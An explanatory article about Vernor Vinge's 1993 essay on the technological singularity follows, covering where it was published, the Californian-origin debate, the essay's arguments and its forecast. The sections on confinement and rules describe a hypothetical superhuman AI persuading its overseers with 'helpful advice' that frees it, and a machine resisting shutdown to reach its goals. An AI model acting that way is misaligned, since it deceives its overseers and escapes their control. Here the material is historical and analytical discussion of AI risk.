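# Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity and where it was published

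## Vinge, his essay and the claim of a Californian origin

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than our own begins to drive progress and older models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is one of the best-known statements of the idea. Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, prepared the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A shortened version came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine of the Californian counterculture based in Sausalito, just north of San Francisco.

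Many people now know the idea of the technological singularity without knowing Vinge's essay. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who wrote that the idea had become so common in science fiction and the tech industry that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". People tend to credit such an idea to whoever talks about it most, which these days often means the technology companies around San Francisco. Vinge's essay is a good place to check whether they deserve the credit, because the record of who wrote it, who asked for it and who printed it is fairly complete.

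### Vinge's life and work

Vinge (2 October 1944 – 20 March 2024) was born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, according to Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, a reprint of the New York Times obituary. His family later moved to East Lansing, Michigan, where his father taught geography at Michigan State University. Vinge earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics there in 1966, then a master's (1968) and a doctorate (1971) in the same subject at the University of California, San Diego.

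In 1972 he began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University, a separate institution in the same city. He moved to computer science after he started "playing with real computers", as he put it, and taught networks and operating systems. The 1993 essay still gives the address of the university's Department of Mathematical Sciences. He retired in 2000 to write full time. His colleague John Carroll recalled that Vinge liked teaching and was popular with students, but could only really find time to write between semesters.

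Vinge began publishing fiction before he moved to California. His first story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds* in 1965, a year before he graduated in Michigan. He is better known for *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet under false names in a shared virtual world. It appeared a year before William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace". By Vinge's account, the idea came from an evening in the late 1970s when he and a stranger were using an early instant-messaging program, each trying to work out the other's name. Vinge gave up and claimed to be a personality simulator whose artificial nature would show if it kept talking. Afterwards he realised that he had just lived a science fiction story.

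Vinge won the Hugo Award, the leading prize in science fiction, for *Rainbows End* (2006) and two earlier novels. The earlier ones, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), belong to a series in which superintelligent beings, some kindly and some malevolent, occupy one region of the galaxy. James Frenkel, who edited nearly all of Vinge's work from 1981 on, said that these beings were how Vinge used the singularity in his fiction. *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a long novel on much the same subject as Vinge's March 1993 talk in Ohio, was published shortly before he gave it.

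Vinge died at 79 in an assisted living facility in the La Jolla area of San Diego. Frenkel gave the cause as Parkinson's disease. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), the obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, gives the same date and cause.

### The essay and where it appeared

Locus also credits the 1993 essay with introducing the concept of the singularity, but in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes a short opinion piece he published in *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The 1993 essay was a second and much fuller attempt.

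In his essay, Vinge called the turning point the Singularity, with a capital letter. Its cause is what the British mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that follows once machines can design better machines. Vinge thought a separate artificial intelligence was only one way to get there. People might also reach superhuman ability by joining themselves ever more closely to computers and networks, a route he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run at higher speed, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a higher kind.

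The text reached the public in several forms:

- 30–31 March 1993: Vinge speaks at the VISION-21 symposium in Westlake, Ohio. VISION-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland. The center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute cosponsored the event.
- December 1993: NASA prints the paper in the symposium's proceedings, Conference Publication 10129. NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) places it first among the featured speakers' papers, starting on page 11.
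- Winter 1993: *Whole Earth Review* prints the shorter text in its issue no. 81. The contents list of Whole Earth Review's *Winter 1993* (1993) has it on page 88, with the title cut down to "Technological Singularity".
- Afterwards, online: Vinge keeps a copy of the symposium paper on his San Diego State web pages. The Carnegie Mellon University pages of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who also spoke at the symposium, hold a copy of the magazine text, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*.

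Vinge presented the paper at VISION-21, and NASA printed it (the NASA version). *Whole Earth Review* also published the essay (the magazine version), in a form Vinge described as "slightly changed" from the NASA version.

Vinge's essay appeared in the official NASA proceedings and in a magazine at nearly the same time. The magazine was a quarterly. Issue no. 80, Whole Earth Review (1993), is dated 12 September 1993, and no. 83, Whole Earth Review (1994), is dated 12 June 1994. That puts no. 81, which carried the essay, in about the middle of December 1993, the same month that NASA gives for its report. A reader in California may well have had the magazine before the proceedings were easy to find.

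### The Californian origin claim

The Californian origin claim is that ideas about superhuman AI and its dangers arose in California's technology culture. In the strong version, engineers, investors and futurists around San Francisco came up with the idea of a superintelligent machine, along with the hopes and fears about it, and everyone else got the idea from them. In the weaker version, the idea may have started elsewhere, but Californians gave it its current shape and following.

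The strong form of the claim needs evidence from before 1993. Popular Science's obituary of Vinge describes an AI industry whose leaders are "openly indebted" to his work, though it names none of them, and much of that industry has its headquarters in the Bay Area. This makes the claim appealing, but Vinge's later influence on Californian companies doesn't show where he got the idea.

Even if the idea of the singularity did originate in California, that would not be a good reason to dismiss it as a local fashion. Vinge's forecast relies on a trend in computer hardware that was not specific to California.

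Vinge's essay cannot prove or refute a claim about the origin of a whole family of ideas, but it can help test the evidence people usually cite. If the author, audience, sponsor and magazine had all been from the Bay Area, there would be no way to tell which of them mattered. In this case the evidence is mixed. Vinge lived and taught in California, but he gave the talk at a Holiday Inn in Ohio, and most of the people on NASA's attendee list gave addresses in or near Cleveland. The main sponsor was NASA, the federal aeronautics and space agency. The essay then went to a magazine in Sausalito published by a Californian nonprofit. The author and the magazine therefore support the claim of a Californian origin, while the audience and the sponsor count against it.

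The claim is hard to judge partly because "Californian" can refer to a state, a region or a culture. Vinge was Californian in the first sense, having studied and worked in the state since the late 1960s. But he was not a Bay Area figure, as San Diego State, where he worked, is about 500 miles from San Francisco and was not part of Silicon Valley. The magazine, based in Sausalito, was clearly a Bay Area publication. An address is weak evidence of culture, because an engineer in Ohio or a neighbour of the magazine could either share the outlook or detest it.

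The best-known critique of that culture also shifts between these senses. In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron gave the name "the Californian ideology" to a blend of counterculture, free-market belief and faith in technology. RealClearBooks' *The Californian Ideology in Ruins* (2025) describes it as a marriage of the yippies, the prankster radicals of the 1960s, with the yuppies of the 1980s. In the copy that Geert Lovink (1995) posted to the mailing list nettime, Barbrook and Cameron first attribute the new orthodoxy to writers, hackers, capitalists and artists "from the West Coast of the USA", which includes both San Diego and Seattle. In the next paragraph they narrow its source to the bohemianism of San Francisco and the high-tech industry nearby. Vinge fits the first description, but it is far from clear whether he fits the second.

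A later critique hardly depends on geography. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL from the names of seven movements, which they treat as one ideology. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarianism takes its name from the event that Vinge described.

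### Three separate questions

Asking where the idea in Vinge's essay came from raises at least three questions, which require different kinds of evidence.

One question is where somebody first stated the idea. The answer depends on dates and texts, and it is easy to get wrong. The Locus obituary dates the concept to 1993, but Vinge said he first tried to state it in print in 1983. His essay also quotes earlier statements by Good, on the intelligence explosion, and, at second hand, by the mathematician John von Neumann, who used the word "singularity" about technological change in the 1950s.

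Priority is also hard to assign because parts of an idea can come from different places. Vinge told the radio program *Fresh Air* in 2000 that his inspiration came partly from Moore's law, the 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore made that observation while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley company. Proponents of the Californian origin claim can fairly cite this Bay Area component of Vinge's forecast, but the conclusion he drew from the trend did not necessarily come from the Bay Area as well. The Artdaily obituary traces his vision to his immersion in computers at San Diego State, which is also in California but is hardly the origin that proponents of the claim mean.

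Forewords, mastheads and funding lines show who asked for the essay and who printed it, and they are usually more reliable than anyone's memory of influence. The invitation came from Ohio, which shows that somebody there wanted to hear the idea. According to NASA's foreword, the organizers wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields, and Vinge qualified as a scientist and well-known novelist. The decision to print the essay in Sausalito is evidence that a magazine's editors were interested too. These decisions don't reveal where Vinge found his ideas, but they bear on the weaker form of the claim, that California mattered mainly as the place that took the idea up and spread it.

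The hardest question is whose values the essay carries. Answering it requires reading the text for what Vinge wanted, what he feared and whom he expected to lose out, because the essay's place of origin can't settle it. Barbrook and Cameron show the risk of judging by location. Inventaire's *The Californian Ideology* identifies them as English media theorists at the University of Westminster, so the critique that made the Californian ideology famous came from London. Presumably, a paper presented at a hotel in Ohio can likewise express a Californian outlook, and a professor in San Diego can write without one.

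In their TESCREAL critique, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do more or less any intellectual task) go back to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. This is a claim about intellectual descent, and the tradition they name developed on both sides of the Atlantic. A reader could therefore accept it and reject the claim of a Californian origin, or the other way round. Critics of the AI industry often make both claims together, but evidence for one does not by itself support the other.

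## What the essay argues

Vinge's forecast does not depend on anyone building a thinking machine from scratch. In the NASA version, Vinge lists four ways in which technology could produce minds greater than ours:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
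- The links between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more likely, since any one of them would be enough. This is a weaker reason for confidence than it looks, because all four routes would suffer if computer hardware stopped improving. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the biological route depends on it too, though less directly.

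In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) still called the wide range of projects one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. He no longer listed biology as a separate route, but he added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. Digital Gaia needs cheap and plentiful hardware too.

### From computer hardware to a date

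Vinge bases his prediction on computer hardware, which had improved at a very steady rate for decades. He expected it to keep improving until machines matched the human brain in raw computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated when that would happen, and in August 1992 most participants at a workshop on machine intelligence agreed with him that it was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge gives similar dates without showing how he arrived at them. He writes that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

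Vinge gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Naming a year makes it possible to prove a prediction wrong, while someone who says "in thirty years" can repeat it every year.

Vinge partly acknowledges a gap in his inference. We may be able to predict from hardware trends when a machine will have the computing power of a brain, but not when anyone will know how to program one. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with plenty of false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That makes 2030 a rather early limit, because if hardware caught up near the end of Moravec's range, in about 2032, the software would come later still. Vinge must have expected either that hardware would catch up early or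 that one of the other routes would succeed first, but he does not say which.

### Why progress would speed itself up

Vinge's central claim is that technological progress, which people now drive, will be much faster once something more intelligent drives it. He argues that this progress will include creating still more intelligent minds in still less time, a runaway process that Good had called an intelligence explosion.

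Vinge supports the claim with an analogy. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only way to test a change is to let some animals live and others die. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so we solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought machines that could run such simulations far faster would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals.

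The essay has no equations, but a simple example shows what runaway improvement requires. If the first superhuman machine takes two years to design a better one, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, then all the generations fit within four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. In general, if the first step takes a time T and each later step takes a fraction r of the time of the step before, the total never exceeds T/(1 − r), provided that r is less than 1. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the difficulty grows exactly as fast as the designers' ability, then r equals 1 and every step takes two years, so improvement doesn't accelerate.

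The argument depends on whether r stays below 1. Vinge's analogy gives one example of a great speed-up, from natural selection to human thought, but it does not show that each speed-up leads to another. Humans have long been intelligent without redesigning their brains to be more intelligent, although Vinge could reply that brains are much harder to redesign than computers.

Physical experiments might also slow progress, since a machine that thinks quickly still has to wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says that AIs would have to spend some time on physical tests, but that this probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. Sceptics and believers disagree about how much of science is thinking and how much is waiting, and the answer surely differs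 between fields such as mathematics and medicine.

Geoffrey Landis, who moderated the symposium panel discussion that NASA printed with the papers, raised a more basic objection when he asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that it couldn't, if designing a thing means understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet, but that builders of the largest computer systems were already working differently. They used tools to produce partial solutions, picked out the good ones with other tools and their own gut feeling, and then did more of whatever worked. In the end, he said, the makers of a thinking machine would not understand it any more than parents understand their children. His answer describes fairly well how engineers now train neural networks, whose inner workings they understand only in part.

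Vinge wrote in the 1993 essay that the singularity would make old rules disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Ten years later he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but would find it very difficult to plan for a hard one.

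Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes a later essay in which Vinge argued that a hard takeoff was possible, partly because of how humans rose among the animals and partly because malicious software such as the Slammer worm had spread across the internet very rapidly. The worm is a poor example because it shows how fast a finished program can copy itself, whereas a hard takeoff requires somebody or something to invent better programs.

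### The signs to expect on the way

Vinge expected the signs of the approaching singularity to be unclear. He thought critics of machine intelligence would get favorable press for some years, because there would be little to show them until hardware matched the brain. But he expected other signs, one of which science fiction writers had already noticed. When they tried to extrapolate carefully, they soon reached a point beyond which they could say nothing. Vinge expected other creative people to face the same problem, and said he had heard thoughtful comic book writers worry about how to be spectacular once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

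The most consequential sign of the approaching singularity was that automation would replace higher and higher levels of work. Vinge wrote that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already taken over much low-level drudgery, and that an ever smaller elite was doing the truly productive work. He expected the old predictions of technological unemployment to finally come true.

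Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the general culture. By 1993, the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

The appearance of these signs would support Vinge's forecast much less than their absence would count against it. Automation can take jobs, and ideas can spread quickly, even if no machine ever becomes more intelligent than a person.

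The event itself might come without clear warning. Vinge imagined researchers whose earlier models had all been "catatonic" adjusting a few settings and getting something quite different. He could compare the months that followed only to the rise of humankind. Despite his optimism about technology, he wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

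### Why it might never happen

Vinge takes seriously the possibility that he is wrong. He mentions the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, but spends more time on a practical dispute about how much computing the brain does.

The dispute comes from the 1992 workshop, which the computer manufacturer Thinking Machines Corporation held under the title "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". As Vinge remarks, people who attend an event with that title are unlikely to think the project impossible. They generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a brain. But they disagreed widely about hardware:

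- One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, which means that the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful.
- The majority accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years to parity.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. In that case the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short, a factor of ten billion.

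If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold increase takes about fifty. On the lower figure, machines would have matched the brain by about 2007. On the higher one, they would do so in about 2042, well after Vinge's window closes. Vinge concluded that in this case we "might never see a Singularity", but the calculation implies only a delay.

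Vinge had another reason for saying never. Each generation of hardware was harder to design than the last, and he thought engineers would need to automate the design work to keep up. If machines never became clever enough to help with it, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". This period would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

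By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the best objection. He wrote that people might get all the hardware they needed and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind, because they couldn't manage software that complex. He proposed a half-serious law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under such a law, if hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, the limit on software's effectiveness would rise by only the same fixed amount each time.

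*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge's notes for a programmers' conference, has a similar scenario, in which programmers have to choose between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) developed the idea more fully and called the result the Age of Failed Dreams. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop asking for more powerful hardware because nobody can use it, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then fails, even though there may be no physical obstacle. Vinge pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering about and asking where the Singularity was. But he told the same audience that he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

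### Why a ban would not work

Vinge argues that if the Singularity is possible, it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first.

Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim elsewhere in the essay that nobody could control a superhuman machine. If he is right, winning the race would bring disaster rather than an advantage, and governments that understood this would have no reason to compete. Each would want a ban and would want the others to keep to it.

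I think the argument survives in a slightly different form.

 

Vinge's argument covers every advance in automation, and most of the steps towards a superhuman machine are useful and look harmless. A government that wants to refuse the last step has to recognise it first, and Vinge expected even the researchers to be taken by surprise. Governments also have to trust one another, because a state willing to give up a dangerous machine may still build one if it can't check what its rivals are doing.

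The case against a ban therefore depends on how well governments can check whether others are complying, which Vinge does not discuss. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, lists among Drexler's later ideas a kind of transparency that would let rivals verify each other's commitments and so ease a race. If it worked, a ban would no longer just give the advantage to whoever ignored it.

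Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, shares Vinge's pessimism but not his certainty. Bess argues that people should not build such machines until somebody can show that they are reliably stable and obedient, but expects the logic of an arms race to be hard to resist and sees little reason in the historical record to count on restraint. This seems a better statement of the point than Vinge's, because it gives people a reason to prepare for restraint to fail, whereas Vinge's claim that restraint is useless would give them a reason not to try it.

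Vinge came to see the race itself as a danger. In the 2003 notes, he wrote that the most nightmarish hard takeoff would be one where two states race for superhuman power through separate secret projects. The equivalent of decades of espionage might happen in the last few hours, with all human judgement surrendered to some very destructive goals.

### Could people use such a machine safely?

Drexler, best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence was coming and was a threat. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could examine such a machine's results and use them safely if they constrained it with physical barriers or rules, but Vinge rejected both methods.

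Vinge argues against physical confinement by asking us to imagine being locked in our own house, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than we do. At that rate, a year of our thinking would take about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of our time we could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set us free.

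Speed helps the prisoner in this thought experiment less than it appears to. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than a guard who takes one minute to reply, the wait amounts to nearly two years of thinking time, but thinking can't supply facts about the guard that the prisoner has no way to learn. The guards can also slow the machine down, or stop it while they study what it has produced.

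Even a confined machine would give advice, because people would build it to use its answers, and useful answers change what people do. If they can't tell good advice from advice with a hidden purpose, they are in danger no matter how fast the machine thinks. They could refuse all advice they don't fully understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit. This argument is stronger than the one about speed. Vinge's example contains both, but he doesn't separate them.

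A sealed laboratory is an excellent way to contain molecular machines, which would have to get through its walls, but it doesn't help against an intelligence that only has to persuade the person reading the results. According to Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* outlined such a laboratory for experiments with molecular machines. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person.

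Vinge also assumes in his example that the prisoner wants to get out, as we would, because we are animals. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* quotes Drexler's objection that our expectations about intelligence rest on biological intuitions, because every intelligence we have known evolved, and creatures that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. A machine with a different history need not share the drive to preserve itself. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't reach the goal if it is off. This applies only to a machine that pursues its own goals over time, and Drexler disputes that people need to build that kind of machine.

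The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that may not harm people. Vinge argues that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

Vinge made a related point on the panel. When Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would compete with one another, the virtual reality pioneer Myron Krueger objected that computers would cooperate unless somebody programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be the ones whose creators had a motive for making them competitive, according to the transcript NASA printed.

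Both claims are plausible, but Vinge gives no evidence that safe rules must make a machine less capable. Some clearly would, such as a rule that a person must approve every action. Others might have almost no effect on performance, and most customers would rather not own a machine that might harm them, just as an airline does not buy the fastest aircraft if it tends to crash. The argument is much stronger where the harm falls on people other than the buyer, as with weapons, because the buyer then has less reason to give up performance for safety.

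Rules could also fail for a simpler reason, even without competition. *Deep Dive* (2023), a rereading of the essay thirty years later, praises Asimov's laws as a device for fiction but points out that they would not cover many situations in a complicated society.

Later writers on AI risk disagree about these replies, but the premise about speed has lasted. *If Anyone Builds It* refers readers to the book's argument that machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. That is a hundredth of Vinge's figure, but at that speed a year of human thought would still take less than an hour.

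In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, by contrast, Drexler (2018) argued that people first had to imagine advanced AI by extrapolating from human thinking, because the AI of the time was rudimentary, and that they should now rethink those models in light of real systems. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* sums up one result as superintelligent systems without superintelligent agents. People would divide a large task into parts and give the parts to separate systems, so there would be no single agent to confine. Vinge's point about competition still applies, however, because somebody would have a motive to build a unified agent if it did the work better than the divided system. Neither man's argument settles whether a unified agent would do the work better.

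### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house is only what Vinge calls weakly superhuman, a mind like ours that runs faster. He thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speed-up, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind.

Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like. He doubts that a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, though rewiring it first might change that. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence concerns the weak kind, and believes that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

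If a strongly superhuman mind is to us as we are to a dog, our guesses about it should be about as good as a dog's guesses about mathematics. Vinge more or less accepts this and describes only a few features that he thinks such minds would need. They would probably consist of many competent parts, and they would exchange information at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows.

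### What he feared and what he hoped for

Vinge writes that a world run by superhuman minds could be "pretty bad". Humans might go extinct, but he says that may not be the most frightening possibility, and he suggests thinking about the different ways we treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as components in machines or as servants inside larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a single-minded dedication that today would put them in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

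The essay expresses hope as well as fear. Vinge calls Asimov's dream of obedient robots wonderful, and imagines a willing slave a thousand times more capable than its owner, which could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He adds that one of his own wishes might be to become one of these godlike beings.

Vinge also thought that people could still influence the outcome of the Singularity, even though they couldn't prevent it, because they would be the ones to start it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, but cautioned that it may not be clear which way to push.

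Vinge suggested intelligence amplification (IA), which he thought was probably an easier road to superhumanity than AI alone. He argued that humans have already solved the hardest problems of being intelligent, so building on what we have should be easier than working out what we are and then constructing it from nothing. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI research, and possibly as wild, but he did not want AI research to get less money.

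Most of the projects he proposed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, artists to work with graphics programs as partners, and engineers to let people use computers without sitting in one spot. He suggested treating a networked team as a single organism with its own rules of order, though he warned that in politics such a system would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. Of these projects, the internet was progressing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

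Other proposals involved direct connections to the nervous system. A link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Because adding such a link to a developed brain looked so difficult, Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the connection in place.

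Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would turn out to be clearly safer than AI, but he concluded that he couldn't say it was. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. The essay adds that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. In 2010 Vinge still thought that sudden and extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because we are "naturally bloody-minded", though a gradual version might be.

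Intelligence amplification (IA) usually appeals to people because it keeps humans in charge, but Vinge replies that humans in charge are part of the danger. This is uncomfortable for him, and it also weakens his case against AI, since he allows that a machine might lack our worst instincts. However, his argument about competition implies that machines may acquire those instincts after all if people build them to beat their rivals.

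### Whether good and evil would still apply

Near the end, Vinge supposes that everything goes as well as possible. Humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and people can live as long as the universe lasts. Even then, he argues, a mind would have to grow to live forever, because one that never grew would resemble a tape playing in a loop after a few thousand years. He asks what fellow feeling a mind that has grown great enough could have, looking back, with the person it used to be.

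Vinge gives another reason to doubt the notion of the self. If minds can exchange information fast enough, they can copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He says this can be seen as a very old hope, an endless place where we truly know one another, but that it also looks a lot like the worst case he described earlier.

Vinge does not choose between these views. He argues that the new era would be too different to fit our notions of good and evil, which assume isolated, unchanging minds joined by slow connections. He thinks some kind of ethics would still apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish self from others by the speed of the connection between them. He also thinks that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

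This is the least convincing part of the essay. It may well be hard to say whether two merged minds have wronged each other, but it would clearly be bad for superhuman minds to kill everyone alive today, as Vinge had said a few pages earlier. His doubt applies to the judgements that successors might make about their own lives, so it gives people living before the Singularity no reason to stop caring which kind they get. His advice about pushing the avalanche in a better direction makes sense only if they care.

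### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge made two predictions about timing. The first, "within thirty years" of the talk, expired in March 2023. The second, a window from 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

The shorter deadline passed in 2023 without anyone creating superhuman intelligence. The fairer reading is that this prediction failed, because Vinge wrote in the body of the essay that the creation would occur during the next thirty years. In the abstract, he predicted only that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. One could therefore argue that people had the means in 2023 but had not yet used them, though nobody can check that until somebody succeeds.

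How badly Vinge's prediction failed depends on how sure he was. A reader commenting on *Deep Dive* points out that "during" the next thirty years does not mean "in about" thirty years, and guesses that Vinge would have put the chance of success by 2023 at around 75 per cent, with another 8 per cent for the decade after that. On those figures, someone who knew only that the event had not happened by 2023 should have given it an 8 in 25 chance, or 32 per cent, of happening in the following decade. Vinge gave no such figures, though, and there is now far better evidence to go on than a guess about how confident he was in 1993.

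In 2003 Vinge still called the longer window reasonable. When friends asked him in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, he said it was still the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe, and within the same dates. Hardware seemed to be keeping up with Moravec's projections.

The software objection of 2003 has since lost much of its force. Vinge had named progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computers as two trends to watch. AI has advanced mainly through neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and are trained by engineers instead of programmed piece by piece. According to *Deep Dive*, engineers repurposed graphics processors for this work because these chips are good at parallel processing. The developers of neural networks have therefore found a use for more powerful hardware, which nobody could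 do in the Age of Failed Dreams.

The Singularity has not happened, and the human era has not ended in any sense Vinge would have recognised. In 2010 he described the Singularity as creating, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. AI systems now outperform people at many demanding intellectual tasks, but not all, and people still run the governments and companies that decide what to do with the results.

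In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), his notes for another conference, Vinge described a soft takeoff as one that takes years and whose beginning and end may even be debatable. If the takeoff is soft, people could still disagree after the end of 2030 about whether he was right.

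## Where the idea appeared before 1993, and what the essay drew on

When Vinge gave his talk in Ohio, he had been writing about superhuman intelligence for about thirty years. He started his first story on the subject as a schoolboy in Michigan, and by his own account he first used the word "singularity" for it at a conference in Pittsburgh. These earlier statements provide a test of the strong form of the claim that the idea originated in California.

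### Two stories, 1966 and 1981

Vinge began "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In his original plot, scientists would try the link on chimpanzees first. He told the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story instead.

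The hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee with access to a computer that holds all the US government's information. He can recall a classified report on pass codes or the instructions for flying a light aircraft, but he has trouble finding the one fact he needs among billions, and he stalls the aircraft just after take-off. He escapes from a secret complex under the towns of Ishpeming and Negaunee in Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

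John W. Campbell bought the story for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, which printed it in March 1966. Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!* lists the publisher as Condé Nast, of New York. The story gave Vinge the idea he later called intelligence amplification. In 2003, he told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the ending also mentions some consequences of a singularity, without using the word.

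Vinge conceived "Bookworm, Run!" before he moved to California and, as he admits, before he knew anything technical about computers. This makes it less likely that he absorbed its theme, a link between mind and computer, from Californian engineers, but he could have absorbed it from Californian writers. He had thought he might be the first to write about such a link, and later conceded that he was wrong. In the 1993 essay he cites the story for this theme next to "Kings Who Die" by Poul Anderson, who lived near Berkeley. The magazine *If* printed Anderson's story in March 1962, but Vinge does not say whether he had read it when he started his own.

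Dell published *True Names* in February 1981. Its two main characters take over so much of the world's computing capacity that they briefly become far more than human. Their powers come from a worldwide network, whereas Norman has a link to a single machine. *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, reports that many internet veterans named the novella as an influence on their ideas about privacy and anonymity. In the 1993 essay, Vinge cites the novella for a smaller point, that somebody might build a mind equal to a human one on weak hardware if they were willing to let it run slowly.

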